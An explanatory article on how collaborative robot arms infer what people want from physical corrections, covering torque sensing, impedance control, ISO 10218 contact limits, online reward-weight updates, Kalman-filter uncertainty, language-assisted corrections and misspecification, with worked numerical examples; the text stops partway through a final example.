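# How robots learn what people want from physical corrections and bodily signals

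## What can a robot sense of the person working beside it?

Collaborative robots are robot arms that work next to people without a fence between them. Engineers have mostly treated what a person does to or near such an arm as a hazard to manage. Some researchers in human–robot interaction also treat it as evidence, because a push on the arm, a pause, a tiring muscle or a frown may indicate what the person wants from the robot or how the person is doing.

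A robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table where someone is working. It holds the cup high, and its route passes over the person's laptop. The person reaches up and pushes the arm down. This is a physical correction, a push, pull or twist that a person uses to change a robot's motion while it works. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use a similar scene in *Physical Interaction as Communication* to ask what should happen once the person lets go. Under the usual controllers, the arm rises again and continues over the laptop.

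### What the arm measures, and what it needs other sensors for

A robot arm has far better data about itself than about the person. Sensors in each joint record its angle, and the controller computes the hand's position from the angles and the lengths of the links. Many collaborative arms also measure torque, the twisting load on a joint. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) lists a torque sensor in each of the arm's seven joints; the arm is common in research. The German Aerospace Center's *Mechatronic design of the LWR III* describes such a sensor in the center's own lightweight arm. Strain gauges, whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch, sit between the gear unit and the arm's structure, so friction in the motor and gears does not mask the load.

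To estimate contact force from these readings, the controller calculates the torques that gravity and the arm's own motion should produce, subtracts them from the measured torques, and attributes the remainder to something outside the arm. If a person presses down on the robot's hand with 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water, a shoulder joint 60 centimetres away carries an extra 18 newton-metres and an elbow joint 30 centimetres away carries an extra 9. The pattern across the joints also helps to locate the touch. *Intrinsic Sense of Touch for Intuitive Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Iskandar, Albu-Schäffer and Dietrich, 2024) describes a system that used only force and torque sensors in the arm, with no artificial skin, to follow a person's touch across the robot's surface and recognise the traces as letters and numbers.

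The robot cannot tell from the remainder alone what caused it, though. If the cup holds 300 grams more coffee than the controller's model accounts for, the arm registers a steady downward pull of about 3 newtons. That is more than the roughly 2.5 newtons that Franka Robotics lists as the force needed to guide its arm by hand.

A robot needs more equipment to sense anything about the person beyond the point of contact. Depth cameras record how far away each point in the image is, and software fits a moving skeleton to those measurements. Motion-capture systems follow markers or sensors on the body. Eye trackers estimate where a person is looking. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin, and an electrocardiogram records the heartbeat, including small variations in the time between beats. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework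 for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) lists skeleton tracking, gaze and EMG as ways to detect a co-worker's intention, but says that noise makes such sensing less effective in practice.

The main difficulty is interpreting the signals, and better sensors would not remove it. *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics* (2026) separates what a device on the body can measure (joint angles, pressure, muscle potentials, heart rate) from what it has to act on, such as intent, effort, fatigue and comfort. Inferring the second from the first depends on context. A muscle fatigues with use, producing less force until it rests, and this changes what a given muscle signal means. Strong activity in the seated person's shoulder could come from a hard push or from a tired shoulder making a moderate one.

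### Why the arm goes back to its old path

Impedance control makes a robot behave like a spring and damper, so that it yields to a push and then returns to its path. The spring exists only in software. Cambridge Control Lab's *Franka Impedance Control* builds such a controller by connecting the robot's hand to a target position with virtual springs and dampers. In its simplest form the controller commands

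force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity),

where K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damper, which resists fast movement and keeps the arm from bouncing.

*Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) gives a back-up spring in one of its controllers a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. At that stiffness, a steady push of 30 newtons lowers the cup by 30 ÷ 300 = 0.1 metres, or 10 centimetres. Users of the Franka arm can set the stiffness anywhere from 10 to 3,000 newtons per metre. At 3,000, the same push moves the cup by one centimetre. At 10, the spring would have to stretch three metres to balance the push, which is several times the arm's reach, so in practice the arm goes limp.

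When the person lets go, the spring still pulls upwards with 30 newtons and only the damper opposes it, so the cup rises 10 centimetres. The planned position has kept moving along the trajectory, the sequence of positions the robot is to pass through. If the cup travels at 20 centimetres per second and the person held it down for two seconds, the arm rejoins its plan 40 centimetres further on, at its original height. The formula does not adjust the planned positions in response to the push, so the person has to push again or keep holding.

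A robot arm's standard responses to a push include softening its springs, stopping, going slack, moving in the direction of the force and changing its timing. Losey and colleagues point out that each of these may be perfectly safe, but afterward the robot resumes the task as it had planned it before the push.

### What the safety standards cover

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets detailed rules for such contact. Its new edition, published in February 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how the second part absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on collaborative robots. A designer can have a person guide the robot by hand, have the robot keep its distance by monitoring speed and separation, or permit contact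 and limit its force. A designer who permits contact must now measure forces and pressures, and distinguish a clamped body part, which cannot escape, from one that can recoil. The limits are in an annex that officially counts as guidance, though the main text refers to it.

Those limits rest on pain. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, they derive largely from a study at the University of Mainz that recorded when slow pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. For impacts shorter than half a second the limits are at least twice as high. Engineers then convert a force limit into a speed limit:

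v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H),

where F_max is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body tissue, and m_R and m_H the effective masses of the robot and of the body part it hits. A lighter arm may therefore move faster. The 2016 specification itself concedes that its data are limited and open to revision, and the 2025 edition kept the values unchanged.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that in Europe, since 7 September 2026, following the new edition has created a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Directive safety requirements it covers. The standard's scope is narrower than that of the research. ISO (2025) excludes household products, healthcare and service robots that the public can reach, so the standard covers the coffee scene at a factory bench but not in a kitchen. It limits contact but doesn't interpret it, so the same limit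 applies to a correction, a stumble and an angry shove if they produce the same force on the same part of the body.

### Treating the push as evidence

Losey and colleagues observe that people often push a robot on purpose because they think it is doing something wrong. Such a push is evidence of what the person wants. Inferring what they want from it requires four ideas, all older than this application.

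A feature is a measurable aspect of a motion, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt, or how much of its route lies over the laptop. A reward function is a formula that scores a motion, here usually a weighted sum of features. A large negative weight on height means the person dislikes the cup being held high. Losey and colleagues scale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and subtract a penalty for the person's effort, since people would rather not push at all. The robot plans the trajectory with the best score, but only the person knows the right weights.

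Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Researchers usually apply it to complete demonstrations. A correction contains less information than a demonstration, but the robot can use it during the task.

Working backwards requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which people are more likely to choose better actions, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. An action that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) describes this as treating people as "noisily optimal".

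Suppose the height feature is 0.9 on the robot's plan and 0.4 after a push, and that pushing takes one point of effort from the person. The robot starts with two hypotheses about the weight on height and gives each a probability of 50%.

| Weight on height | Score if the person does nothing | Score if the person pushes down | Chance of a push | Belief after one push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (height does not matter) | 0 | −1 | 27% | 27% |
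| −4 (a high cup is bad) | −3.6 | −2.6 | 73% | 73% |

One push raises the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to 73%. Another similar push raises it to 88% if it is independent of the first. The robot never becomes certain, because the model allows for people who push for no good reason.

The laptop doesn't affect this calculation, because a cup that moves straight down still passes over it. Whatever weight the laptop deserves, it adds the same amount to both scores. The person may have pushed only because they feared a spill on the keyboard, but the robot would learn about height. A real arm also has to handle a continuous range of possible pushes and weights, so it needs a faster learning rule than a table with two rows.

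### Wants, next moves and states

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish between inferring what a person wants done, what the person is about to do, and what state the person is in, such as tired, stressed or distrustful of the robot. In the coffee scene, the person wants the cup lower, may be about to reach for it, and may have been startled by it. The robot should respond to the first by changing its route, to the second by approaching more slowly so it doesn't hit the hand, and to the third perhaps by moving more gently for the rest of the afternoon.

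The three also differ in how well they can be checked. A prediction that the hand will reach the cup in half a second can be checked half a second later. An estimate of a person's state has to be checked against some measure, and the available measures disagree. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) surveys 80 works on robots that adapt to individual workers, many of them to the worker's performance or fatigue. In one, researchers matched a robot's speed to the worker's and measured stress with an electrocardiogram. Production stayed high and measured stress fell, but stress is partly how a person experiences the work, which an electrocardiogram may not capture.

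What a person wants is the hardest thing to check, because researchers have not agreed on what an intention is. Hoffman and colleagues find that most studies reduce it to a choice among a few goals, positions or strategies. A system that can pick the right object out of four is useful, but its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would handle a wish that wasn't among the options. Inferring goals and predicting movements also overlap in practice. Some systems infer the goal first and use it to predict the movement, while others classify the movement and infer the goal from that.

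Cutting across all this is whether the person meant to communicate. The push on the arm is normally a deliberate message, like a spoken command. An implicit signal is behaviour that carries information though the person did not mean it as a message to the robot: a glance at the cup, a hand that slows down, a tensing shoulder. Belardinelli (2023) explains the appeal of such signals in a review of gaze. The eyes tend to move ahead of each step in a task, so a robot that follows them can work out the current goal early, and the person is spared the effort of spelling it out. (Losey and colleagues call even a deliberate push implicit communication, in the sense that the person never states the weights.)

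The distinction affects which model is reasonable. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose an action for its results, so it suits a push far better than a heartbeat, which people don't choose. For fatigue, workload and frustration, researchers therefore tend to train a statistical model on recorded examples, with bodily measurements as the input. Both approaches can misread an accident, since an elbow that knocks the robot's arm produces torques much like those of a correction.

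People also start using signals deliberately that they once gave without meaning to. Someone who notices that the arm slows down at every glance may start glancing at it to slow it down. A model that learned from people who were merely looking will misjudge what those deliberate glances mean.

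## How does a push become a new goal for the robot?

To learn from a push during the task, a robot has to revise its weights while the person's hand is still on the arm. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) presents a rule simple enough to run in that time, a single line of arithmetic. Losey and colleagues later published more tests and the full derivation, which shows what the robot assumes about a person each time someone pushes it.

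### The hidden weights

In symbols, the reward function from the coffee scene is

reward = θ · φ − λ × (size of the push)²

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values, θ (theta) is the list of weights, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The constant λ sets the penalty for the person's effort in pushing. The robot can compute φ but not θ, which differs between people and can change from day to day.

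Bajcsy and colleagues treat θ as part of the state of the world, like the arm's joint angles, except that no sensor can measure it. A push gives the robot indirect evidence about θ. The researchers assume that people choose pushes according to the Boltzmann model, with each push scored by its long-run value, meaning the reward that would follow if the robot behaved perfectly from then on. Under this assumption, how likely a push is depends on θ, so the robot can learn from it. It could learn nothing from random bumps, which would be equally likely whatever θ was.

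A problem in which an agent must act while part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An exact solution would give the best action for every combination of arm position and belief about θ, including moves made to learn more about θ. But someone pushing a robot needs a response within milliseconds, or a second at most, and nobody can compute an exact solution that fast. For an arm with seven joints, the state consists of 14 angles and velocities plus one weight per feature, all of them continuous. Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not find an exact answer within one second even for a toy problem with a four-number state.

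### Three approximations

The researchers start with the simplifying assumption that the robot will learn the true θ at the next instant. This turns the problem into a QMDP, in which gathering information has no value, so the robot can estimate θ and choose a motion separately. The drawback is that the robot never acts to find out what the person wants. It also plans as though nobody will push it again. The researchers want this, because a robot that expected pushes could come to rely on the person to move it.

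They also have the robot keep only the most probable value of θ instead of a probability for every possible value, so it has no record of how sure it is.

The last approximation replaces policies with trajectories. The robot plans a single path from start to goal, rather than a full policy that prescribes an action for every state the arm could be in. It follows the path using impedance control, which makes the arm act like a spring and damper. Working out the long-run value of a single push is slow, so the robot estimates which whole path the person would have preferred and compares it with its own.

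### From a push to an intended path

A push acts on the arm at one moment, and a path has many. To fill in the rest, the robot borrows a technique that Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, developed for bending a robot's path under a person's hand:

intended path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U

U represents the push at the moment it happened and is zero at all other times, and μ scales its effect. The matrix A links each point of the path to its neighbours, so moving one point also moves the others, except the start and goal, which stay fixed.

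Suppose the plan has five points between start and goal, and the person presses down at the middle one. With the simplest version of A, the points move in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 2 : 1. If μ is set so that the middle point drops 9 centimetres, its neighbours drop 6 and the outer points drop 3. Without the coupling, only the middle point would move, and the robot would infer that the person wanted a 9-centimetre notch in the path.

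This step is a guess, because the person corrected only one part of the motion and the formula estimates what they want for the rest. The formula also keeps the plan's timing, so it can't represent what someone wants when they push because the arm is moving too fast. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different approach.

### The update rule

The robot now has two complete paths, and it adds up the features along each to get the totals Φ(planned) and Φ(intended). It assumes that the person would choose a path with a high reward that doesn't stray too far from the plan. After an approximation that avoids summing over every path the person could have chosen, the probability of the intended path is roughly

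exp( θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − λ × distance² ),

where the distance is measured between the two paths. The probability is high for weights that score the intended path above the planned one. The distance term doesn't contain θ, so it drops out when the robot compares one set of weights with another.

Without a further constraint, the robot could raise this probability forever by inflating the weights. The researchers therefore add a prior, a bell curve centred on the weights the robot started with. If α (alpha) is the variance of that curve, the best weights after one push are those that maximise

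θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − (1/2α) × |θ − θ_old|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ_new = θ_old + α × [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)].

Features that the push increased gain weight, and features that it reduced lose weight. Engineers usually tune the learning rate, α, by hand, but in the derivation it represents how far off the starting weights might be, so the robot should take large steps when its original goal is very uncertain. Each further push changes the weights again in the same way.

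Take a robot that scores closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, both from 0 to 1, with α set to 0.5.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Feature on planned path | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Feature on intended path | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Difference × 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| New weight | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Under the old weights, the planned path scores 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78 and the intended path 0.74, so the robot chose the planned path. Under the new weights, the planned path scores 0.73 and the intended path 0.79, so one push has reversed the ranking. A real arm repeats the update at every timestep during contact, so it would need a smaller α.

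The weight on keeping the cup upright also fell, because the person tilted the cup slightly while pressing it down and the rule treated the tilt as intentional. The next section examines a possible remedy, which is to change only one weight per push.

The robot then searches for the best path under the new weights, and the virtual spring pulls it towards that path. When the person lets go, the cup no longer rises to its old height. The new path may differ from the intended one because the robot uses the intended path only to adjust the weights.

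Losey and colleagues replan the whole motion from its original starting point. Replanning from the robot's current position would save computing time, but it would keep moving the spring's anchor to the person's hand, so the arm would offer no resistance. People use that resistance to feel where the robot is trying to go and whether they need to keep correcting it.

### Why not simply follow the bent path?

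Once the robot has an intended path, it could simply follow it, which is what Losey and O'Malley designed their technique to do. In their experiments on a haptic device (a motorised handle that pushes back), people used less force and moved better with this technique than with impedance control alone.

A bent path, however, rejoins the original plan after a fixed interval, so the push doesn't affect anything after that, whereas a changed weight affects the rest of the task. Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of a robot with two obstacles ahead. When a person pushes it away from the nearer one, the new plan also leaves more room around the other, without another push. Similarly, a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

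Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where a robot carried coffee over a laptop and a simulated person kept guiding it back to a better route. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

Mistakes spread just as widely. If the person wanted the cup low only because one table had a hard edge, the learned weight would still lower the cup over every table, while a bent path would be wrong in one place at most. A single push can also be interpreted in many ways. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. They tested a scene in which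 a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of their models could identify which object to avoid from examples of moving the robot. One of them could when the examples showed the laptop being moved instead, with the robot's motion held fixed. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would think to move an object instead of the robot.

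Bajcsy and colleagues studied learning within a single task. They left open how long a learned goal should last and when the robot should apply the new weights to the next task.

### How much do the approximations cost?

To measure how much performance their fast rule gives up for its speed, Losey and colleagues compared it with a fuller solution that keeps a probability for each possible θ. They could run the fuller solution only in a very small world, where a point moved on a flat plane and θ was either 0 or 1. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's weights from the start. When the simulated person behaved as the Boltzmann model predicts, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the fuller solution, a difference of about 13%. The researchers call this difference negligible next to the gap between either method and an arm that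 doesn't learn.

The comparison covers only some of the approximations. The fuller solution is itself a QMDP, so it also assumes that θ is about to become known, and it never gathers information. The simulation therefore doesn't measure what the robot loses by never exploring.

### The first test with people

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method with ten people at the University of California, Berkeley, using a seven-joint Kinova arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and made a different mistake in each. In one it tilted the cup, in another it held the cup too high above the table, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop. Every participant did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control, for a total of 120 runs of 15 seconds each. The researchers varied which controller people used first.

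With the learning robot, people applied less force and spent less time in contact, and the arm's path came closer to the desired one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The evidence is probably weaker than that p-value suggests, because the reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated the 120 runs as independent observations, although they came from only ten people.

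The participants also filled in a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, scored so that higher is better.

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The gap in understanding is large, partly because one of the statements was that the robot had learned from the person's corrections, which an impedance controller cannot do. The result for predictability is more informative. People found the learning robot no easier to anticipate, and a second question, on whether its responses were surprising, also showed no significant difference. One participant reported that after a hard enough push the arm sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then did the task correctly. People also improved slightly on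 their second attempt with impedance control but not with the learning robot, which may mean that a spring-like response is easier to get used to. A robot that replans after each push may do the right thing without the person being able to tell what it has inferred.

The researchers chose the goals themselves and showed each participant the robot's original path and the desired one before the run. They needed a known goal to score the robot against, but this means the robot recovered a goal people had just been shown. The study didn't test how well the method works when people's wishes are vague or change halfway through. All ten participants also had technical backgrounds, and may have been quicker than most people to work out what kind of push the robot would respond to.

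The learning problem was also about as easy as it could be, because each task had only two features, path length and the one the robot had got wrong, and only one weight was unknown. The study measured path quality only on the feature that needed correcting, so side effects on other features would not have shown up. It also compared the learning robot with one that retained nothing from each push, so it doesn't show that people are better off with learned weights than with a bent path, and the evidence for that comes from the simulation.

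### The rule's older relative

The update rule was already used in coactive learning, where a system proposes something, the user improves it a little, and the system adjusts its weights by the difference in features between the two versions. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied this to robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, so that people would not have to demonstrate a perfect motion, which is hard with an arm that has many joints. In a longer account, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let people choose a better path from a ranked list on a screen, or take hold of the arm and move one point of the path by hand.

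This older work also supports the rule, but with a weaker assumption. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that people choose nearly the best path, allowing for effort. Jain and colleagues require only that, on average, each correction achieves some fraction of the possible improvement. They prove an upper bound on average regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds of feedback, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. Corrections that make things worse add a further term to the bound. The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights captures what the user wants. Because it bounds a long-run average, it doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn fast enough to help someone who has 15 seconds to save a cup.

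Their robots also used a much richer set of features. Objects had properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp or hot, and the weights applied to pairs of properties, so a robot could learn not to move heavy things over fragile ones. In supermarket checkout tasks, the researchers scored each method using expert ratings of the path it ranked highest, with a maximum score of 1. The learning method averaged 0.89, a planner with hand-written preferences 0.57, and one based only on geometry 0.40. Robots already trained on other tasks also started better with new objects and in new surroundings, which is some evidence that learned weights carry over between tasks.

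In the small user study, five undergraduates trained a Baxter robot and two trained a PR2. On average they gave about three re-rankings and two single-point corrections per task, and training Baxter took about five and a half minutes per task. Bajcsy and colleagues' contribution was to run the rule while the robot was moving, with force as the only input, and to show that the rule follows from a general account of what a push means.

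Researchers still use the weaker reading of a correction, which treats it as better than what it replaced but not necessarily ideal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) applies this reading to 876 corrections from 120 people and replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible scoring function. It also takes into account when people step in, which Bajcsy and colleagues' rule does not.

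### Keeping track of doubt

A robot that stores only its best guess treats a weight learned from ten pushes the same as one picked up by accident. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give the example of a laptop near a table. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the arm also moves away from the table, so the robot learns to avoid both, even though the person may not have minded it crossing the table.

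Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an uncertain estimate with noisy measurements. The update looks the same as before, except that a gain K replaces the fixed learning rate α. For a single weight, and leaving out a term that lets preferences drift over time,

K = P × H / (H² × P + N),

where P is the robot's current uncertainty about the weight (its variance), H is how much the feature changes when the weight changes, and N is the noise in people's corrections. After each correction, P shrinks to (1 − K × H) × P.

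With P = 1, H = 0.5 and N = 0.25, the gain for the first correction is 1, and the uncertainty falls to 0.5. The gain for the next correction is 0.67, so the same push moves the weight two-thirds as far. If the laptop is far from the robot's route, H is close to zero and the robot learns almost nothing about laptops, however hard the person pushes.

The robot can use P in two ways. During teaching, it can start from a place where its path will run close to the table, so that the person's next correction will resolve its uncertainty about the table. This restores some of the exploration lost by using the QMDP. Once nobody is there to correct it, the robot can plan for the worst case among the weights that are still plausible, and so keep away from the table.

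Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on simulated users. Each simulated user corrected just the worst point of each path, moving it towards where it should have been, which breaks the filter's assumptions about noise. The filter still learned faster than the fixed-rate rule, and faster again when it could choose among 48 arrangements of the scene. Rearranging the scene is easy in a virtual environment, but a robot in a workshop can usually choose little more than its starting position. P also measures uncertainty only about the weights of features the robot already has. If the person cares about a feature the robot lacks, the robot can become more certain while still being wrong about what the person wants.

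### Reading several pushes together

Updating the robot's goal separately after each push assumes that each push makes sense by itself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies a task in which the pushes make sense only together. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and moving the second arm restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone wrongly learns that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

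Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. For each candidate θ, they add up the rewards of all the paths along the way, giving later ones more weight, and subtract the total effort. They then compare this score with the best possible score for the same number of pushes if θ were the true goal. A first push that squeezes the bag no longer counts heavily against a goal of protecting it, because even the best sequence would have to include a similar push.

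Nine people tried the task with two real arms, five times each, and the robots had to identify the right goal out of three. They were right 82% of the time when they considered the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when they compared only the final path with the original, and 31% when they interpreted each push separately, which is slightly worse than guessing. Comparing only the final path also means the robot must wait until all the corrections are over. In a simpler web-based simulation with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence, so the advantage of using the sequence depends on the task being one that no single push can fix.

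The researchers assigned the goals, as in the Berkeley study. Choosing from a short list of candidates was also easier than finding weights on a continuous scale. To find the best sequence of pushes for a given set of weights θ, a computer has to search over both when and how to push, which takes too long to do while someone is holding the arm. The researchers therefore run that search in advance for a sample of weights, and the robot looks up the results as the pushes arrive.

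## Which part of a push was meant, and what if the robot has no concept for it?

The person who pressed the cup down in the worked example also tilted it slightly, so the robot lowered the weight on keeping the cup upright from 0.8 to 0.7. Accidents like this are common because it is hard to move one part of a seven-joint arm without disturbing something else. The robot then learns something the person never meant to teach, and the person must push again to undo it.

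The problem is worse if the robot has no feature for tilt. Someone who twists the cup upright will usually shift the robot's hand slightly too. If height is the robot's only feature, it will attribute the whole correction to height.

### Updating one weight at a time

Losey and colleagues deal with accidental changes by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot works out how much each feature differs between the planned path and the intended one, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness to the table rose by 0.4 and uprightness fell by 0.2, so the robot updates only the weight for closeness.

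| | Closeness to table | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| New weight, updating everything | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| New weight, updating one feature | 0.5 | 0.8 |

After a single push, the two robots behave almost alike. The first would give up 0.1 in uprightness for a gain of 0.14 in closeness, and the second would require a gain of 0.16. But an arm repeats the update at every timestep of contact, so a small error that is always in the same direction adds up.

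The rule simplifies a more careful calculation. If the person wants to change the weight on only one feature, the ideal push would change the features the way the robot's best path would change them if that weight changed. The robot could compute this ideal change for every feature and pick the feature whose ideal change best matches the actual push. That takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that the push changed most, provided the features are on comparable scales.

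A person can still correct several things during a task, because the robot chooses again at every timestep which feature to update, but it may choose the wrong one. If the push had raised closeness by 0.2 and accidentally cut uprightness by 0.4, the robot would have learned only from the accidental change, leaving the weight on closeness at 0.3 and lowering the weight on uprightness to 0.6. Updating both weights would at least have raised the one on closeness to 0.4.

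Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation with three features: path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and did not care how close it came to them. With perfect corrections, the rules gave identical results. The researchers then added noise and made the simulated person tend to pull the cup towards their own body. On average, the person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. The robot that updated every weight learned a false preference about distance early on, and the person used later corrections to undo it. The researchers had added exactly the kind of error that the one-weight rule is designed to filter out, so the size of the benefit depends on whether real people make similar errors.

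### What happened with real people

Twelve people then tried both rules on a seven-joint Kinova arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high, and only the weight for height needed correcting. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so the weights for height and angle both needed correcting. The researchers told participants which features the robot's model included and which rule it was using, but not how to push.

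| Updating one weight, compared with updating all | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the path the robot learned | Better | Better |
| Height on the path the robot learned | Worse | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

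As intended, the rule made people less likely to spoil the cup's angle by accident when it was already right. But they also had more trouble fixing the height, the one thing they were trying to fix. A plausible reason is that the push sometimes tilted the cup more than it lowered it, and the robot then ignored the lowering. Losey and colleagues conclude that the rule helps when several things are wrong and that its value in simpler tasks is unclear.

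The robot ended with better weights under the one-at-a-time rule, which would matter if it did the task again. But the rule did not save participants any effort, and the arm's path during the run was about as good with either rule. Participants also rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and less likely to need what it had learned undone (p < 0.01). They knew which rule they were working with, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect their expectations.

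### Adding words to the push

The size of a change is a crude guide to what someone meant, and people can often say it in words. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets a person speak while correcting the robot. A language model takes the remark and outputs the features it concerns, a suggested change to each feature's weight, and a confidence in each suggestion. The robot then combines these with the push.

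It does so by adjusting how freely each weight can move. Abi Nader and colleagues keep α, the robot's initial uncertainty about a weight, large for features the person mentioned and shrink it almost to zero for the rest. They treat the language model's suggestion as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. For a single weight, these assumptions give

change in weight = (D + m/v) ÷ (1/v + 1/s),

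where D is the change in the feature caused by the push, m the suggested change, v the variance of that suggestion and s the robot's prior variance for the weight.

Suppose the person presses the cup down, tilts it by accident and says "lower". For closeness, D is 0.4 and s is 0.5. If the language model suggests an increase of 0.3 with a variance of 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by (0.4 + 0.6) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.25. For uprightness, which the person did not mention, s might be 0.005, and the language model gives no estimate. The tilt of −0.2 then changes that weight by only −0.001. A vague remark such as "stay away" would put more than one feature on the list and lower the confidence, so the push would count for more.

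In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining them with speech in simpler ways. People who corrected a virtual car with a gaming steering wheel found the system easier to understand and more collaborative. But a steering wheel moves in only one way, so people are less likely to change something by accident than with a robot arm. *Masked IRL* (2025) handles vague remarks in a related way, by having a language model compare a demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person wants the robot to stay away from.

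The robot can also ask about a feature when it is unsure whether the person cares about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on the fact that people tend to keep a feature steady across demonstrations when they care about it. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to control it. The robot names that feature and asks for more demonstrations with it in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm, the learned reward function improved only when the robot named the feature. It got slightly worse when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and also when it first showed people what it had learned. The gain was about 0.02 on a normalised scale, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The method needs several demonstrations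 to compare, so it could not interpret a single push.

### When nothing on the list fits

Speech helps only if the robot has a feature that matches the words. Designers choose the features in advance and cannot foresee everything people will care about. Tracking uncertainty, as the Kalman filter does, doesn't solve this, because it applies only to the features already chosen.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot also consider that none of its hypotheses is right. This condition is called misspecification: what the person wants, or how the person behaves, lies outside the robot's model. Their method uses a number in the Boltzmann model that researchers normally fix in advance. With that number, β (beta), written out, the model is

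probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × cost),

where cost is reward with its sign reversed. If β is zero, the person is equally likely to do anything. If β is very large, the person almost always chooses the cheapest action.

Bobu and colleagues treat β as unknown and infer it together with the weights θ:

P(θ, β | action) ∝ P(action | θ, β) × P(θ, β).

High values of β become more probable if some θ makes the person's action look sensible, and low values become more probable if none does, because the action then looks random to the robot. The researchers call the inferred β situational confidence because it shows how well any of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person did.

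In a small example, the robot knows about height and distance from the laptop, but not about tilt. It considers it equally likely that the person cares about height (hypothesis A) or about distance from the laptop (hypothesis B). The person can do one of three things.

| Action | Cost under A (height) | Cost under B (laptop) |
|---|---|---|
| Press down | 0 | 2 |
| Pull sideways | 1 | 0 |
| Twist the cup upright | 2 | 1 |

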